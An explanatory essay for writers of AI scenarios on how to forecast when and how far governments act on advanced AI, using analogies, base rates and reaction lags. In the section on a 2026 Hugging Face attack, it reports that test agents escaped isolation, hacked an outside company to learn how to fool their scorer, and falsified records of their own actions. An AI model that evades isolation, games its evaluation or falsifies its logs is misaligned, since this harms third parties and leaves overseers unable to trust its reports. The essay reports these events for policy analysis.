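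Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who both study forecasting, designed a procedure to prevent this and tested it. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who probably know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
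4. Each expert lists the similarities and differences, rates every case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand. In the experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the highest-rated case.

When asked about a hostile takeover bid for a telecommunications company, one expert thought of a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so that outcome became the forecast.

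Green and Armstrong used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and dropped the answers of experts who recognised a conflict. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
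| Sports players threatening to strike over pay | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee disputing the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding how many plants to build | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Manufacturer offering a supermarket chain a new way to sell appliances | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries in a dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses demanding more pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | **28** | **32** | **46** |

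Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy was 38 percent among experts who could think of only one analogy and 56 percent among those who thought of two or more. It reached 60 percent when an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. Green and Armstrong report the same figures of 32, 46 and 60 percent in the 2007 journal version.

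The experts did worse when they made the final forecast themselves, getting 42 percent right. In 22 cases their forecast contradicted their own analogies. They were right in only a quarter of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent. Talking the problem over with colleagues made no difference, and long experience in managing conflicts did not help.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small, and the 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, so the experts who came up with analogies may have known more. There is some evidence against that explanation, because 44 of the 106 forecasts in the unaided column came from experts who had tried to think of analogies and failed. Those forecasts were 34 percent accurate, slightly better than the unaided average. If the method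 only separated well-informed experts from the rest, this group should have done worse.

None of the eight conflicts involved a government responding to a powerful new technology, and even the improved forecasts, made with structured analogies, were right only 46% of the time. If a scenario contained three decisions as hard to predict as these, and the errors were independent, a writer using the same method would get all three right about one time in ten (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46).

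Related work gives further reasons to distrust unaided judgement. *The Ombudsman*, a companion study by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 expert forecasts of the same kind with 169 by novices and found the experts little better. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, forecasts made with high confidence were right 28 percent of the time, while those made with low confidence were right 41 percent of the time. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, role-play was the most accurate method, with 62 percent of forecasts correct, compared with 45 percent for structured analogies.

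### From single cases to base rates

Even a writer who uses several analogies may have picked them because they support the same conclusion. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on three books about power and technology, describes how Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* uses the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet to argue that democracies can shape a new technology for the public good. The review calls these curious choices, because private companies now dominate American spaceflight and the open internet also made mass surveillance easier. It suggests better examples, such as the limits on weapons of mass destruction, or water and electricity supply. These are also successes, so they can show that public control is possible but not how often it happens, which a forecaster also needs to know.

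To set expectations from history, a writer needs a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team designing a course for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that it would take between 18 and 30 months to finish a proposal. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the earlier projects when making a first guess, but had not thought to use that knowledge.

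### Will the US government control the first AGI?

One exploratory study applies this method to government control of new technology, an issue that nearly every superintelligence scenario has to address. It starts from a list of important technologies since 1880, compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, that includes the car, the laser and the first synthetic virus. It then counts how many of them the American government controlled when they first appeared. "Control" means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. This can include joint projects with companies, but not ordinary regulation. Some cases count as fractions because several bodies developed the technology under different arrangements. For instance, the electronic computer of 1943 counts as one third under American government control.

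| Group of technologies | Under US government control | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| Developed during a world war or the Cold War | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Developed in peacetime | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| High cost (over about $1 billion) | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Low or medium cost | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

The costs are scaled to the size of today's economy, so that a project which took up a large share of a small economy counts as expensive. Frontier AI is very expensive, so the study's author suggests giving each high-cost case three times the weight of the others. The three controlled high-cost cases then count as nine and the eight high-cost cases as 24:

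(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31%

The estimate can account for war and peace in a similar way. At the time of the study, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 56 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose the United States and China spend those ten years in a cold war, and 70 percent of later years are peaceful. The base rate for the later years is 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 35 = 23.8 percent, and the overall figure is 0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × 23.8, or about 30 percent. With ten years of peace, followed by 80 percent peaceful years, the result is about 20 percent. The adjustments for war and for cost overlap, because war is the reason governments paid for many of the most expensive projects, so a writer should not simply add them together.

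How far can anyone trust the original 28 percent? A rough 95 percent interval comes from the standard formula for a proportion, which treats the cases as independent draws from one larger population:

0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 27.5) ≈ 0.28 ± 0.17

That gives a range from about 11 to 45 percent, which includes every other estimate of control so far (19 to 38 percent). The gaps between the groups are even less certain. By the same method, the 15-point gap between war and peace has an interval of about minus 17 to plus 48 points, so these figures alone are not enough to show that war makes any difference. Relabeling one high-cost technology would move that group's rate to 25 or 50 percent.

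The formula also makes the data look more reliable than they are, because the technologies are not a random sample. The study's author notes that the list leaves out CRISPR, the gene-editing method, and the F-35 fighter programme. Adding the F-35 as a controlled case would raise the base rate from 28 to about 31 percent, and adding CRISPR as an uncontrolled one would lower it to 27. One reader also objected that some entries are as broad as "nanotechnology" while others are single laboratory results. Splitting a few of the broad private technologies to create five additional entries would lower the rate to 24 percent.

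The definition of control matters at least as much. Government employees finished the work themselves in 6.04 of the 27.5 cases, or 22 percent, and contractors completed the other 1.67 controlled cases. A writer who uses "control" to mean a project run by government staff should therefore start from 22 percent instead of 28. One who also counts licences and security rules should start much higher, because governments closely regulate aircraft and drugs no matter who invented them. The study has no figure for this broader definition.

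Whether a technology counts as private also depends on which stage of its development is considered. The list counts the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although armed forces later became some of its most important users. A reader also objected that, by this standard, AI has already escaped government control, since the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the state. The study's author replied that nobody knows which step towards AGI will prove crucial.

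The study measures who controlled a technology when it first worked, but many scenarios depend on whether a government will take over a project that private companies have already built into a large industry. To estimate how likely that is, a scenario writer would need to count how often governments took over valuable private technologies that suddenly became important to national security. The 28 percent figure is still a useful check on confidence. The historical record doesn't support treating government control as nearly certain or as hardly worth considering, so a writer who does either needs strong evidence about AI in particular.

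### Retraining after automation

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example of a bad analogy, a version of the familiar argument that retraining workers helped after earlier waves of automation, so governments should respond to AGI with retraining too.

In Khong's form, the argument is that earlier waves of automation (A) took over paid work (X), and the workers settled into new kinds of jobs while society grew richer (Y). AGI (B) will also take over paid work (X), so those workers will settle into new jobs too. The first premise does not establish why the earlier workers found new jobs. Retraining programmes may have had little to do with it, so even a perfect match between the two cases would not show that the programmes work.

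The larger problem with relying on history appears when a scenario spells out what displaced workers would do next. Suppose AI can do all office work as well as a person. Displaced office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The AI Futures Project asks whether there would be enough of those jobs, how long automated researchers would need to solve robotics so that machines could do the manual jobs too, and what the companies renting out AI labour would have reason to do. Earlier automation turned out well because machines replaced people at particular tasks and left plenty of others that people did better, so displaced workers had new jobs to move into. A general AI system could learn the new jobs as well as the old ones, perhaps before the workers had finished retraining.

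The analogy holds better if AI turns out to be less general or slower to spread. If automating physical work takes ten years longer than automating office work, someone who retrains as an electrician could earn good wages for a decade. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will move through the economy over decades, the past is a much better guide. Supporters and critics of retraining may therefore agree about the history but disagree about how soon robots will be able to do physical work. Jobs in which people insist on a human are harder to assess. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that work after superintelligence will be very people-centred, but a scenario that relies on this needs to specify how many such jobs there would be and who would pay for them.

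### A century of change in ten years

The difference in speed weakens almost any comparison between a past crisis and an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It asks readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happening by 1935.

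In this compressed history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and people walk on the Moon by mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts around seven months. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a single year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

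If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, the same events would just happen sooner. But people and their institutions would not speed up tenfold, so Forethought offers a second version. In it, technology advances at its historical pace over the full century, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People have to make the same number of decisions about the same inventions in a tenth of the waking time.

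Neustadt and May regard the Cuban missile crisis as a model of good decision-making, but its outcome depended partly on how much time leaders had. Kennedy's group had nearly two weeks to question its first ideas. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". A crisis over a fast-moving AI system might not allow as much time, which would weaken a scenario writer's use of the missile crisis as evidence that leaders stay calm when the stakes are high enough.

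Institutions with fixed timetables have a similar problem. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. That rule may help explain why the key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times faster, a 15-day notice period would cover as much change as 150 days do now.

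Capable AI advisers could shorten some of these delays by drafting laws or analysing evidence within minutes. Forethought accepts that such advisers might help a great deal, but expects human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. How much these would slow decisions is debatable, because governments can also change their own rules in an emergency. The thought experiment cannot settle this question because it assumes that institutions stay slow.

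A scenario writer can adjust a historical precedent for the pace of AI progress. Suppose a legislature usually needs six months to pass an urgent bill. In *AI 2027*, overall AI progress runs at about 5.5 times its normal pace by June 2027. Six months at that pace would bring 33 months' worth of ordinary progress, so the law would take effect when AI was much more advanced than legislators had in mind. If the writer wants the legislature to keep up, the story has to include something that speeds it up, such as emergency powers or a bill prepared before the crisis.

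## Deciding when a government starts to act

A scenario writer who has decided that a government will step in still has to choose when. A year's delay may do little harm in a slow scenario, but in a fast one, a ban on a dangerous AI system could come after the system has designed its successor. The reaction lag is the time between the first good evidence of a danger and large-scale action on it. Writers have handled this lag in three main ways. In some scenarios, the government mobilises late but on an enormous scale. In others, concern spreads slowly through a small circle of officials, or no adequate response comes until it is too late.

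### The case for a late but enormous response

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would seem inactive until it suddenly acted on a huge scale. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, with Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power.

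Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require far-sighted officials, because he thinks few people act on a forecast until it starts to come true. Once AI systems begin to perform as predicted, scientists and executives come to agree about what is coming, and officials follow them. He expected frightening events to help persuade people, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American laboratories.

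One of the two precedents he relies on is Covid-19. He recalls that in late February 2020 infections were clearly growing exponentially, yet almost nobody took the danger seriously, and New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP.

The other precedent is the Manhattan Project, which started far more slowly. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein signed it. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money) to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for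 months. The full effort began only in December 1941. Szilard thought that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

### Two reaction lags and the pace of AI 2027

The length of each lag depends on which event it is measured from. For Covid-19, that could be China's lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 or the events of late February. For the bomb, it could be Einstein's letter, which he signed in August 1939, or the British conclusion of March 1941. The last column of the table applies each lag to *AI 2027*, assuming that the superhuman coder of March 2027 is the government's first good evidence.

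| Precedent | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Large-scale action in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Late February 2020 | Shutdowns, mid-March 2020 | About 3 weeks | Around the start of April 2027 |
| Covid-19 | Wuhan lockdown, 23 January 2020 | Main relief law, 27 March 2020 | About 9 weeks | May 2027 |
| Manhattan Project | British conclusion, March 1941 | Full effort, December 1941 | 9 months | December 2027 |
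| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Full effort, December 1941 | 28 months | July 2029 |

In the scenario, five months pass between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, three more before the superintelligent researcher, and one more before superintelligence. A government that reacted as fast as the United States did in March 2020 could act between any two of these milestones. One that took nine months from the superhuman coder would start its full effort in the month superintelligence arrived, and one that took 28 months would start 19 months after that.

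These results depend heavily on the speed of AI progress, which the AI Futures Project thinks could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Even the slowest response in the table would come in time if the nine-month climb took 45 months, but only the three-week response would if it took about eight weeks. Two writers can therefore agree on how slowly governments respond and still disagree about whether they act in time.

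### Concern that spreads through a small circle

In *AI 2027*, a few officials become concerned earlier than Aschenbrenner's precedents would suggest, but they do less about it. When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February 2027, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list. The Defense Department wants Agent-2's hacking ability, because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Besides OpenBrain's people and the Chinese spies among them, only a few dozen officials know everything Agent-2 can do.

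In AI 2027, news of the stronger models is still spreading slowly through the US government in May. The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but they disagree about the implications. Most other politicians and government employees underestimate the pace, partly because they have no access to the best systems and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. British officials know even less, because OpenBrain promised to show them its models before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company. By August the White House can no longer dismiss AI as the equivalent of good personal assistants, and the mood among informed officials is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War.

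This account explains well how a government can know about a danger and still move slowly. A briefing gives a president information but creates no pressure from voters or Congress, and the people best placed to explain the technology are building it. The President's advisers, who are technology executives, warn him that taking over OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable. Eight months pass between the Agent-2 briefing and the creation of the Oversight Committee in October, close to the nine months that followed the British conclusion of 1941.

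The government's reaction lag also differs from one danger to another. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the President quickly authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. Planning for an AI that escapes human control starts only in August, among a much smaller group of officials who consider such an escape unlikely. A writer who gives the government a single lag would miss this difference.

### The case for no adequate response in time

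In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for a scenario in which governments act too late, though they call for preparation and don't predict failure. The group includes researchers at universities and AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Their argument starts with the speed of AI progress. Historical estimates suggest that once AI systems do all AI research, the feedback loop would be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. If that held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take around five weeks. During a government response as quick as that of March 2020, AI would then advance as much as it would in about seven months at today's pace. During a nine-month response,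 it would advance by seven and a half years' worth.

Governments might also be slow to notice, because companies use the relevant systems internally first. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. Legal and physical safeguards can also take years to build, and defences that depend on the physical world lag furthest behind the threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

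Several things could give governments more time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the whole process, and experiments and supply chains might delay new technologies even after superintelligence exists. The historical estimates also rest on limited data. A scenario that ends in failure should specify what makes a response too late, such as an AI system copying itself beyond anyone's reach, because otherwise the writer can declare any response inadequate.

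### Visible deaths, known enemies and profits

Aschenbrenner's precedents support his forecast only if the conditions that made governments act in 1941 and 2020 would also exist with AI. In 1941 Britain was already at war with Germany, which might have built an atomic bomb first. In March 2020 deaths were rising, and hospitals and laboratories were publicly reporting cases. A danger from AI could instead be secret, disputed and profitable.

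The atomic bomb was secret too, but the government held that secret and could act on it. With AI, the companies know most, and officials may also withhold test results that voters would need to see before they could press for action on them. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that the federal centre for testing AI models had received orders to stop publishing its findings. In September, Axios reported that the White House also planned to keep its new framework for overseeing advanced models secret (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

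Experts and executives also disagree about the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said the risks were overblown, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Officials can also doubt the motives of people who warn about their own products. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their models scared them, and said they faced huge legal liability for a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

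Aschenbrenner suggests that soaring AI companies will make people pay attention, much as the stock-market collapse did in 2020. The biggest weakness in this comparison with Covid-19 is that a profitable boom gives a government a reason to leave the industry alone, whereas a collapse urgently calls for intervention.

The two precedents also involve opposite kinds of action. The Manhattan Project was an effort to build something before an enemy did, while the Covid-19 shutdowns restrained ordinary activity at great economic cost. With China as the rival, the Manhattan Project is a reasonable guide to how a government might join a race, but it provides little evidence that a government would slow its own companies down. Covid-19 is the better precedent for restraint, though it suggests that the public may have to see people dying before a government acts. A writer could reasonably choose a short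 lag before a government joins a race and a much longer one before it restrains its companies.

### Warning shots as triggers

Many scenarios shorten the lag before governments act with a warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident that stops short of catastrophe. A warning shot can make a secret danger public and give doubters more concrete evidence than a forecast. It can also give politicians an occasion to pass measures they had already prepared, as Congress does in the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs.

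People disagree about whether a warning shot would lead a real government to act. Aschenbrenner's account depends on it, since he expects demonstrations of danger to turn a consensus among experts into government action. But people can usually interpret an incident in several ways. They could take a cyberattack by AI agents as evidence that the technology is escaping control, that one company was careless, or that the country needs stronger AI to defend itself, and each reading leads to a different policy. The company can also fix the particular fault and declare the problem solved. And there may be no visible warning, because a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might hide its failed attempts.

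A writer who uses a warning shot should therefore decide who discovers it, which explanation of it prevails and who has a policy measure ready. Writers can compare these choices with a real case from the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

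The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but human investigators rely on the same kind of record, so the falsifications support the worry that later warning shots may be harder to see.

The incident is a close to ideal test of Aschenbrenner's forecast, because AI systems hacked an outside company without any human directing them to. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But it was a mild one, since it hit a company's infrastructure and caused no visible deaths.

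METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The public therefore learned who had attacked Hugging Face ten days after the attack began. The main official responses, counted in days from OpenAI's announcement, were as follows:

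- **Day 2:** A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).
- **Within days:** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill in the House. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a new Commerce Department post to oversee AI security, and auditors whom the department would accredit.
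- **About a week:** President Donald Trump said that he didn't want to restrict the people building AI, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* reported.
- **Day 13:** The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).
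- **Day 20:** Greg Casar, a Democrat, and dozens of other members of Congress demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. On day 43 a statement from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient.
- **About day 50:** Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, as CyberScoop reported.
- **Day 75:** Trump announced a task force on AI.
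- **Day 118:** California sued OpenAI.

Members of both parties reacted within two weeks, which is fast for Congress, but most of them only asked for information. Campaigners wanted Congress to do more. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), published on day 10, called the incident a "historic inflection point" and blamed the lack of federal oversight. The administration kept to the approach of its June executive order on AI security. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in August that the order was meant to be non-regulatory, according to CyberScoop (2026).

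Political concern grew again in September, in large part because of people inside the industry. Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Hawley's letter cited public warnings from AI researchers as well as the attack. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that cited the attack as a reason to slow development and warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Experts thus explained to many politicians what the warning shot meant, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted. His prediction of what officials would do next has been less accurate. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China.

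### California's lawsuit

California took the strongest legal action, even though it had gained the most from the AI boom. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and budget projections that the money had helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

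Bonta sued under California's existing rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the more serious threat is Bonta's request that a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered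 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Filing the suit took almost four months, and a ruling could take far longer. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman coding to superhuman AI research in five months, so a case like this might still be at an early stage at the end of that period. But a scenario that includes only the White House and Congress would have left out the suit.

### The president's changing statements

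Trump's public statements changed faster than federal policy. In mid-September he told reporters that warnings about AI were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", though he also said that "we can put guardrails". On 14 September he went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But his administration had already restricted AI companies in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

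Two weeks later Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies, who signed a commitment to police themselves, which he called "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). On 4 October, 20 days after the "hoax" post, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton emphasised staying ahead of China and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

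The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even counting from 4 October, the report isn't due until the start of February 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. If Amodei's warning of six to 12 months is right, that period would end between March and September 2027, leaving the government between about six weeks and seven months to turn the recommendations into working rules.

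In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, Trump told *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but not to rules that would leave the United States far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

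Accounts of Trump's next sentence in Shenzhen differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed any form of "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strict rules at home, while the second could allow them and reject only international ones. A scenario writer shouldn't base a president's behaviour on either phrase alone. Trump's concern about China is a more reliable basis, since he raised it both when he called the danger a hoax and when he accepted guardrails. A writer could therefore make American restraint depend on what China does, and let the president's tone vary from month to month.

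## Deciding how much control a government takes over AI companies

Once the government in a scenario starts to act, the writer has to decide how much control it takes. Government control could mean that officials test an AI system before its release, or that an agency owns the company and picks its staff. The 28 percent base rate for American control of new technologies isn't enough to decide this, because it leaves out ordinary regulation such as licences. In 2026, the closest the American government came to controlling AI companies was through something much like a licence.

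### Five steps of control

Most forms of control fit on a five-step scale. For each step, the table shows who decides how a company trains its models, when it releases them, whom it employs and how customers use them.

| Step | Training | Release | Staff | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Company | Company, after officials have tested the model | Company | Company |
| Licensing | Company, unless the licence also covers training | Government can refuse or delay | Company | Company, within the licence's conditions |
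| Security contract | Company, under government security rules | Mostly company | Government can exclude people by refusing clearances | Both sides negotiate government use |
| Joint management | Committee of officials and executives | Committee | Committee | Committee |
| Ownership | Government | Government | Government | Government |

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. This first step toward government control takes some of a company's time but leaves every decision to the company. Under licensing, the government has the final say on release. A security contract gives the government more control over the company's internal operations, because it can demand background checks and guarded buildings as a condition of buying from the company.

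A government can skip steps on the scale. It can license a company it has no contract with, or take over one it has never regulated. A company may also agree to a measure freely or because officials have threatened it with something worse, so the writer has to settle which decisions the company gives up and how willingly.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state-led project

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to end up near the top of this scale. He considers the security argument almost sufficient by itself. He thinks no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system. Protecting them would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure rooms, and physical protection for datacentres that only a government can provide.

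He also wants a sane chain of command. He compares leaving superintelligence to a chief executive to giving one the nuclear arsenal, and he warns that a single employee might misuse it unnoticed because AI companies have such weak internal controls. He considers the matter urgent because he expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He therefore thinks any project that builds it will be a defence project, whoever owns it.

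Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines leaders who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he is confident that startups would do worse.

Aschenbrenner's project need not involve literal nationalisation. He suggests the government could work with AI companies as the Defense Department does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes the big cloud-computing firms. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used technology from its military jets in the 707 airliner. Today it can sell airliners freely but stealth fighters only to the government. On the five-step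 scale, that arrangement is a security contract. Aschenbrenner's project would go further and come closer to joint management, since he expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, with the government "at the helm".

One weakness of the comparison with Boeing is that an AI company sells much the same model to the army and to everyone else, whereas a government that is the only permitted buyer of a fighter can dictate terms. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of the company's customers were unaffected. A defence contract therefore gives officials limited leverage over an AI company unless they can also restrict its other sales.

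OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### The case for soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means government control through contracts, security rules, licences and oversight, without ownership. It covers the three middle steps of the scale. The argument for expecting it, made in 2024 partly in reply to Aschenbrenner, is that the government will tighten control one measure at a time as new security worries arise, and will take ownership only as a last resort.

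One reason a government might not take over AI companies is their size. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia about $3 trillion. Their AI laboratories are also closely tied to the rest of their businesses, so a government couldn't easily take over the laboratories alone. American officials also tend to believe that private competition drives innovation, and a takeover would remove that competition.

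Milder measures might also be enough. Officials can require security clearances to guard against spies, restrict who may buy a model to keep it from foreign hackers, and insist on approving the next training run in advance if it worries them. They could also post permanent inspectors inside a company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or demand a special share that lets the government veto major decisions.

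Past takeovers give the argument some support. The US government formed the railway Conrail from bankrupt lines in 1976, took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009. All of these businesses were in financial trouble. In a scenario where the government comes to own an AI company, a collapse in AI investment may therefore be a more believable cause than a frightening new model.

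Soft nationalisation is too broad to be a useful forecast unless the writer names the specific measure and the event that leads to it. If the term covers everything from a visiting inspector to a veto over research, almost any future will appear to confirm the forecast.

### Fear of killing the goose

Officials may avoid even mild measures if they think government control would ruin a successful industry. The President's advisers in *AI 2027* warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

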